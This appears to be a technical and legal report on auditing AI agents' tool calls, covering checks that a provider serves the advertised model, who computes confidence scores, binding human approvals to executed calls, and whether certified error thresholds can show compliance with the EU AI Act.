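Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) make this point in *DiFR* about methods that compare a model's internal numbers, which they call proof of "reconstructability". Their own method also uses the random seed with which the provider sampled each token. A verifier with the seed and weights can predict nearly every token, and in their tests over 98% matched exactly. The method would therefore reveal altered text. It would also reveal a cheaper version of the model, and it detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. A single refund call has about 20 tokens, so the auditor would have to pool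 many calls. She would also need someone other than the shop to hold the digests from the time of the call, since a shop that can edit the log can also edit the seed.

### When the provider hides the numbers

The auditor can't recompute the agent's own score if the model's provider returns no log-probabilities for tool calls, as seems to be the case with OpenAI's API. She can still check that the recorded score and threshold lead to the recorded decision, and that the call matches the payment. The random sample also still works, because it relies on order records, not scores.

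She may also want to know whether the shop was getting the model named in its records, especially if it bought access through a reseller. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test this in *KBF* using only text. They collect obscure numerical questions that the official model answers consistently, rightly or wrongly, and put them to the reseller. Because the official model still sometimes contradicts itself, they first compute an upper bound on how often it does so, as in the refund audit but at 99% confidence. They flag the reseller if its answers differ from the official model's significantly more often than that. The test caught all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. One check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the initial work of finding the questions. In a field study, 7 of 28 endpoints didn't match the model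 they advertised.

Log-probabilities make such checks stronger, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). A provider that hides them for tool calls may still return them for ordinary text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that requests one token at a time and compares average log-probabilities. Individual values are noisy, but the averages revealed changes as small as one step of further training.

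All of these checks apply to the model running at the time. A test in October can't establish which model proposed a refund in May, so the shop needs to run the checks regularly and file the results with its gate records.

### Who computed the score

An agent's stated confidence in its own call is weak evidence because the model that made the mistake also produced the number. If the agent mistook a card authorisation for a charge, that mistake will probably also lead it to report high confidence. Zhao and colleagues report that an outside score has the greatest advantage on such confident mistakes.

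An outside score is also easier to check. If the scorer is an open-weight model, the auditor can download it, run it on the recorded call and check that the new score matches the recorded one within a tolerance. She can only ask a commercial agent for its confidence again, and a new answer doesn't verify the old one. The agent's own log-probabilities fall between an outside score and stated confidence. The serving software computes them, so the agent can't write down a higher number, but they still come from the model that made the mistake.

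Even when the scorer runs outside the agent, the agent's operator has chosen it, run it and kept the log. In *EP Authorization Receipts*, Schrock objects to the usual arrangement because auditors have to trust records "produced by the party whose conduct is under examination".

### Is the approved call the one that ran?

Suppose a support worker approves a $200 refund, and a bug or an attacker changes the amount to $1,200 before the payment software runs. The log then contains a genuine approval and a genuine refund, but the worker never approved that refund. The same mismatch could occur if the agent reuses yesterday's approval.

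Das's proposal of August 2026 closes this gap with a check just before the function runs:

1. The agent's call waits, and the software computes a digest of its arguments.
2. A protected component checks the call against the rules, including any need for human approval, and issues a permission for that digest. The permission works once and expires quickly (after nine seconds in the draft's example).
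3. The component that runs the function computes the digest again from the actual arguments. If it differs, or if the permission has expired or been used, the function doesn't run.

Under this scheme, permission to refund 12.00 can't be used to refund 1,200.00. A timeout never counts as permission, and the operator has to block other ways to issue refunds, such as a direct web request to the payment provider. An auditor could then match each refund on the payment statement to exactly one used permission.

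The match would prove that the approved call ran, but the worker could still have approved a wrong refund. The draft's format for a proposed call has no field for a score or a threshold, and it makes the model version optional. The shop would therefore have to keep its uncertainty record separately and link it to the call record by the call's identifier.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Das, its only author, describes himself as an independent inventor. The draft is intended for "informational" status, not as a standard, and includes no test results. According to the draft, patent applications on some of its concepts are pending. It expires on 28 February 2027 and, under its own notice, should be cited only as "work in progress".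 A companion draft from September, *Tool-Use Binding*, applies the same check to common function-calling interfaces.

Several other drafts from 2026 cover related parts of the problem. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) defines a signed receipt for a call that has already run and lets the caller sign the receipt too. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a common digest for matching records of actions that a person approved. In Schrock's receipts, a named approver signs the exact action with a key that only the approver holds, so a third party can verify the approval without trusting the shop's database.

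In *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, Schrock (2026) counts such an approval as evidence only if the record contains the approver's signature or a digest of the signed approval, and the approval is for the same action. A field asserting that a human approved is not enough. A missing approval doesn't prove that nobody gave one. To use the absence as evidence, someone has to sign a statement of where and when they searched and that they found none.

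## Whether a certified threshold shows legal compliance

An organisation needs much more than statistics to show that its agent complies with the law, even if it has a certified threshold and good records of its gate's decisions.

Suppose the refund shop also sells in the European Union, where a second agent decides which customers may pay in instalments. It writes calls such as `approve_credit(customer=812, limit=300)` or `refuse_credit(customer=812)`. The shop certifies, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of proposed calls are both wrong and executed. It concludes that the agent complies with the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The argument needs six premises:

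1. The law sets a numerical limit on errors, or accepts the one the shop chose.
2. The error that the certificate limits is the harm that the law is meant to prevent.
3. The calibration set represents the cases the agent will meet.
4. The labels in the calibration set are right.
5. The people who receive escalated calls review them effectively.
6. The certificate stays valid when the model, the prompt or the tools change.

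### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Most of the Act's duties that matter for a gate apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas that include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that Annex III names specific uses, so not every system in those areas is high-risk. Annex I covers AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

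The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunds are not among these uses. The instalment agent probably is, because it judges whether people are creditworthy. Adding a person who signs off on each decision may not change this. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines keep a system in the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output in practice.

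*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III uses were due to start. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Some recent papers still give the old date of August 2026. The delay gives the shop time to prepare, but other laws on credit, data protection and discrimination still apply to it.

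Delays to harmonised standards were one reason for the change. These European technical standards give providers a recognised way to meet the Act's requirements. According to a recital of the Omnibus, delays in preparing them and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### What Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 require

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A shop that builds its own credit agent on a model it bought would probably be both.

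The table covers the four articles most relevant to a gate. Its sources are the European Commission's *Article 15* for accuracy, Bauer for oversight, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) for logging, and *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) for testing.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | What a gate can contribute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk | Manage risks throughout the system's life; test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand | A threshold chosen in advance and a test of its error rate | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
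| 12, records | Log the system's operation automatically | Scores, thresholds and decisions for each call | Whether the decisions were right |
| 14, oversight | Let people understand, disregard, override and stop the system | Escalation of uncertain calls | Whether reviewers catch errors |
| 15, accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy in the instructions | A certified error rate with its conditions | Which level is appropriate |

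Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act.

### The law accepts numbers but doesn't supply one

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the shop can't look up whether 1% is low enough. Article 15(2), reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 15*, only requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no major framework for AI regulation, in Europe or elsewhere, states an acceptable level of risk in numbers.

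A law can accept an error rate as evidence without specifying what the rate must be. Article 9(8) requires predefined probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and Article 15(3) requires a declared level of accuracy. A certified error rate is the kind of evidence these provisions call for, but the shop still has to justify choosing 1%.

Any official limit would have to apply to an error rate, because the same score threshold can have very different effects depending on how the model is set up. Yorke had the model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable configurations of the prompt and output. Overall accuracy was similar, between 68.2% and 70.3%. But a rule that sent every answer with a token score below 0.99 to review flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration.

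With the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the rest were right. When the model reasoned before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest were right, hardly better than with no rule. This result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because the software may have read the score from a token before the final answer. But the comparison shows that a regulator who checked only for a threshold of 0.99 would learn almost nothing about how well the rule works.

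### Three proposals for the missing number

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the limit. The authority would fix an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it must hold, as aviation does with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer would then test the system in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of inputs that the model classifies correctly.
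2. Make many small random changes to each input and record the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. Fit a normal distribution to these values and estimate how often such a change would cause an error.
4. Average the estimates over all inputs, and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the resulting upper bound is within the limit. This separates the value judgment from the engineering, which seems right. The automatic braking system is only an illustration, and no real system was certified.

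The proposed test is a poor fit for the instalment agent. It starts from inputs the model gets right, so it misses errors on unaltered inputs, and it excludes deliberate attacks. With simulated typing errors in text, a language model's confidence values often don't follow a normal distribution. The formal guarantee then doesn't hold, although in one exhaustive check the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values.

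The margin, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, also requires a very large sample. Certifying a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero for every image. A 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 inputs, compared with 299 error-free calls in the binomial test. The shop could keep the division of roles and use the binomial test instead.

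Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, leave the number to the provider, who must declare and justify it. Their software runs 43 checks before and after a system goes live. For robustness, it calculates the required pass rate on a set of attacks as

required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

Suppose the shop claims that its agent resists 95% of test attacks, allows a drop of three points, and uses a floor of 90%. The agent then has to resist at least 92%. If the shop had claimed only 85%, the agent would have to resist at least 90%, so a provider can make the test easier by claiming less, but only down to the floor. The floor would come from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once a suitable one exists. The formula therefore still depends on someone outside the company choosing a good floor.

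Paul and Nandy tried the software on a high-risk advice chatbot and a marketing text generator. It found every problem that a manual expert audit had found, eight in the chatbot and four in the generator. The chatbot audit took 18 hours of work with the software instead of 72. This is the most practical test of the three proposals, but it compared the software with a team of experts, and a regulator might read the Act differently.

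A declared number can still be ambiguous. One check found that reviewing 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers was far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. The shop has to declare what it means by "detect", because the required sample size depends on it. Seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad takes 59 answers, while estimating the error rate to within five points, whatever that rate is, takes about 385.

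*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) puts a confidence interval around a single score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness, and compares the interval with a threshold that reflects the operator's risk appetite. The system passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

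A simulation of 1,000 agent episodes ran one check before each action and another after it. The combined score was 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847, so the system passes at a threshold of 0.75 and is undecided at 0.80. Treating the two checks as independent would have raised the lower end of the interval to 0.773, changing the result at a threshold of 0.77 from undecided to a pass. The third value, "undecided", is useful because it keeps an organization from treating a lucky estimate as a pass.

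The word "compliance" in the score's name has no legal meaning, and the paper describes the score as a statistical composite. On a standard German credit dataset, one model scored 0.38, 0.54, 0.63 or 0.70 depending on which of four formulas combined the measures. Each score's interval was less than 0.08 wide, so the choice of formula affected the result much more than sampling error did. Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. For example, the geometric mean of an accuracy score of 0.60 and two other scores of 0.95 is 0.815.

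| Proposal | Who sets the limit | What it limits | What the authors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Perl | A public authority | Failures under small changes to the input | Nothing new; the braking system is an illustration |
| Paul and Nandy | The provider, above a floor | For robustness, the pass rate on a set of attacks | Two deployed systems, against a manual audit |
| Sokolov and colleagues | The operator | A combined score | Credit data and simulated agent episodes |

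### Whose errors the certificate counts

Even with an official error limit of 1%, the certificate might cover different errors from the ones the limit covers. An authority would first have to say whether the limit applies to proposed calls or executed ones, and whose losses matter.

Suppose that approving a bad customer costs the shop 300 dollars, refusing a good one costs it 10 dollars in lost profit, and having a person check a decision costs 4 dollars. The cost rule then sends approvals to a person unless the agent is at least 98.7% confident, but lets the agent refuse customers without a check at 60% confidence. This minimises the shop's costs but leaves out the loss to the customer who can't buy a washing machine. Protecting people like her is a large part of why credit assessment is on the high-risk list.

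An overall limit on errors also doesn't prevent them from falling mainly on one group of applicants. The shop can answer both objections by including the customer's loss in the cost of a wrong refusal and, if it has enough labels, certifying refusals and large groups separately.

A harder case is a call that follows an unlawful rule. If the shop's credit policy penalises people from certain districts, a refusal that follows the policy counts as correct in the calibration set. Better calibration would only make the agent apply the policy more reliably.

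Finding this problem requires a different kind of test. Paul and Nandy sent their chatbot 500 advice requests that differed only in the customer's implied age, income, origin or gender. Three of eight measured features of the answers, including how strongly the chatbot recommended something, varied significantly with these details. The shop could run the same test on credit applications and count how often the decision changes. An uncertainty gate might miss these differences, because the agent can be equally confident in both decisions.

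### Which cases count, and who says they are right

The certificate assumes that future applications resemble the labelled ones, but the provider chooses which cases to label, and that choice can substantially change the measured accuracy. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no answer had changed. A provider would get a similar increase by dropping "unclear" applications, on which the agent is most likely to fail, from its calibration set.

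The remedy is to set the rules for inclusion before anyone sees the labels, draw cases at random, and report every exclusion. Before launch, when the agent has no live traffic, the shop can run it in the background on real applications while staff make the decisions. This gives a realistic sample of applications, though customers may behave differently once they learn how the agent decides.

Labels are a problem even with a perfect sample. For 191 of the 1,199 questions in Yorke's data, all eight configurations agreed on an answer that differed from the human label. The model or the people could have been wrong, or the question may have had no single right answer. In another question, a member of parliament asked for support for a women's refuge in financial trouble. The human coders and five configurations filed this under law and crime, while the other three configurations chose social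 welfare.

A 1% limit means little if reasonable people disagree about 5% of the cases. Credit decisions are also hard to label by outcome, because the shop never learns whether a customer it refused would have repaid. It can instead label whether the call followed lawful written criteria, given what was in the file. If two people label the cases independently, the shop can use their rate of disagreement to judge how strict a limit its labels can support. With these labels, the certificate covers whether the criteria were applied correctly, but not whether they predict repayment.

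### Do the people who approve calls catch errors?

The gate's certificate covers only the calls that the gate runs itself. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 credit decisions. The gate runs 700, of which 7 are wrong, and escalates 300 to reviewers, of which 90 are wrong. If reviewers catch nine in ten of the escalated errors, 16 wrong decisions (1.6% of the total) reach customers. If they catch half, 52 (5.2%) do, even though the certificate is the same.

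Direct evidence on this premise is scarce. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study shows that trained people do follow wrong advice, but the 45.5% doesn't measure the share of the AI's errors that they missed. Ten errors from automation bias could mean that the clinicians caught 10 of 20 wrong suggestions, or 190 of 200. Reading a scan also differs from approving a tool call, where the reviewer may see only a line of code and a score.

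The studies of AI systems discussed above didn't measure how well human reviewers catch errors. Yorke counted the answers that a rule would send to reviewers but had no reviewers, and Paul and Nandy's chatbot delivered its answers without review. There is therefore no good measurement of the share of wrong tool calls that human approvers catch, and a compliance argument that assumes a high share is based on a guess.

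Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively, but doesn't require people to catch every error. Bauer reads it as requiring a real ability to override, which a regulator can't see directly. A regulator can see that the shop appointed and trained a reviewer, but can't infer from this that the reviewer notices mistakes. Sending more calls to people doesn't solve this problem. Kaptein and colleagues, whose company sells software for governing agents, argue that routing every action to a person would satisfy the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose.

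The shop can measure its own reviewers by putting known wrong calls into their queue. If they miss 10 out of 100, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 16%. At that rate, they would approve up to about 15 of the 90 escalated errors in the example above. The planted calls have to look like the agent's real mistakes, and the reviewers shouldn't know which calls are planted. The shop could also test the reviewers with and without the agent's score on the screen, since "0.93" may look like a recommendation to approve.

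### When the certificate lapses but the approval doesn't

A certificate applies to one version of the system under one set of conditions. But under Article 43 of the Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the requirements, only after a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy argue that a new prompt or a rebuilt document index doesn't clearly qualify, even though either can change how the system behaves.

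The team rebuilt its chatbot's index every week. Over six weeks, the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody reassessed the system. A company in this position could have a valid conformity assessment even though the certificate for its threshold no longer holds. It would still have a legal problem, because Article 9 requires continuous risk management.

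All three proposals have a way to limit the damage. Levy and Perl require a new test after any material update or change of use. Sokolov and colleagues' example certificate is due for renewal after 90 days. Paul and Nandy's software responds to changes such as a new index with an automatic retest within four hours and, for more serious changes, a manual review within 48 hours.

However, frequent updates make a full renewal impractical. At 20 labels a day, collecting 299 error-free calls takes 15 days, so a shop that edits its prompt every week would never have a valid certificate. For a small change, it can run the old and new versions side by side on 1,000 recent applications without labeling them. If the gate would execute the same calls under both versions, the 95% upper bound on the share of differing decisions is 0.3%. A certified limit of 1% for the old version then gives a limit of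 1.3% for the new one, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. This comparison works for a new prompt or model, but not if the applicants have changed.

### Outside the EU

British guidance comes closer than the AI Act to describing an uncertainty gate. Yorke examined 19 UK documents on AI in public services, many of them non-binding. One describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers. Another, a framework for testing AI, recommends checking the triggers for handing a case to a person. It also gives an example of a pass criterion, which is that reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable.

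That figure may suit a tool that drafts summaries, but it would allow almost one credit decision in five to be unacceptable, so a threshold chosen for one use can't simply be applied to another. In its general handbook, the AI Playbook, the government asks public bodies to find objective measures for their own systems and sets no common threshold. The main difference from the EU is who does the testing. Under the UK documents, public bodies mostly check their own use of AI, while the Act makes providers responsible for much of the testing.

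The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidance for financial agents, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime framework, covers how firms can authorise, record and escalate an agent's actions, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB. He lists uncertainty as one factor in deciding what to escalate, along with the value at risk, the effect on the customer and whether the action can be undone. He also says no single formula shows whether a human checkpoint works, and cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

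In the United States, the main federal reference is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework. Levy and Perl interpret it to mean that organisations should define their own risk tolerance before they measure anything. They also report that, as of early 2026, Congress had passed no binding AI law.

### Evidence in a file and a finding by an authority

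For many Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, under Article 43(2). The shop would write up its own tests and declare that its agent meets the requirements. Other systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. A supervisory authority may later review the file and can disagree. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties go up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

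A statistical certificate belongs in that file. It can support the testing record under Article 9 and the accuracy declared under Article 15, and it gives an inspector a specific claim to check. It also creates a risk for the shop, because if the shop declares a 1% error rate and an audit later finds 3%, its own file is evidence of the failure.

Evidence about compliance is easy to mistake for a legal finding. Paul and Nandy describe three of the problems in their case studies as "penalty-triggering", but they report no penalty. The label reflects how their team and the auditors read the law. They acknowledge that a passing result covers only the checks in the software, at the thresholds someone set, and can't replace legal judgment.

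Even if all six premises were true, the certificate would show only that the agent makes few errors of a certain kind. The Act also imposes duties on data, documentation, transparency, cybersecurity and quality management. An agent could have a certified error rate of 0.1% and still fail to comply because the shop kept no technical documentation.

Neither Yorke's review of 37 UK and EU documents nor Levy and Perl's survey of the EU, China and the United States identifies an authority that accepts an uncertainty threshold as proof of compliance. Levy and Perl add that no major jurisdiction has held the public deliberation needed to set an acceptable failure rate. Neither work reviews the harmonised standards in detail, and an accepted number or method could well appear first in those standards. The technical specification ETSI TS 104 008 covers continuous auditing, but Paul and Nandy note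 that it isn't a harmonised standard and doesn't specify which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment.
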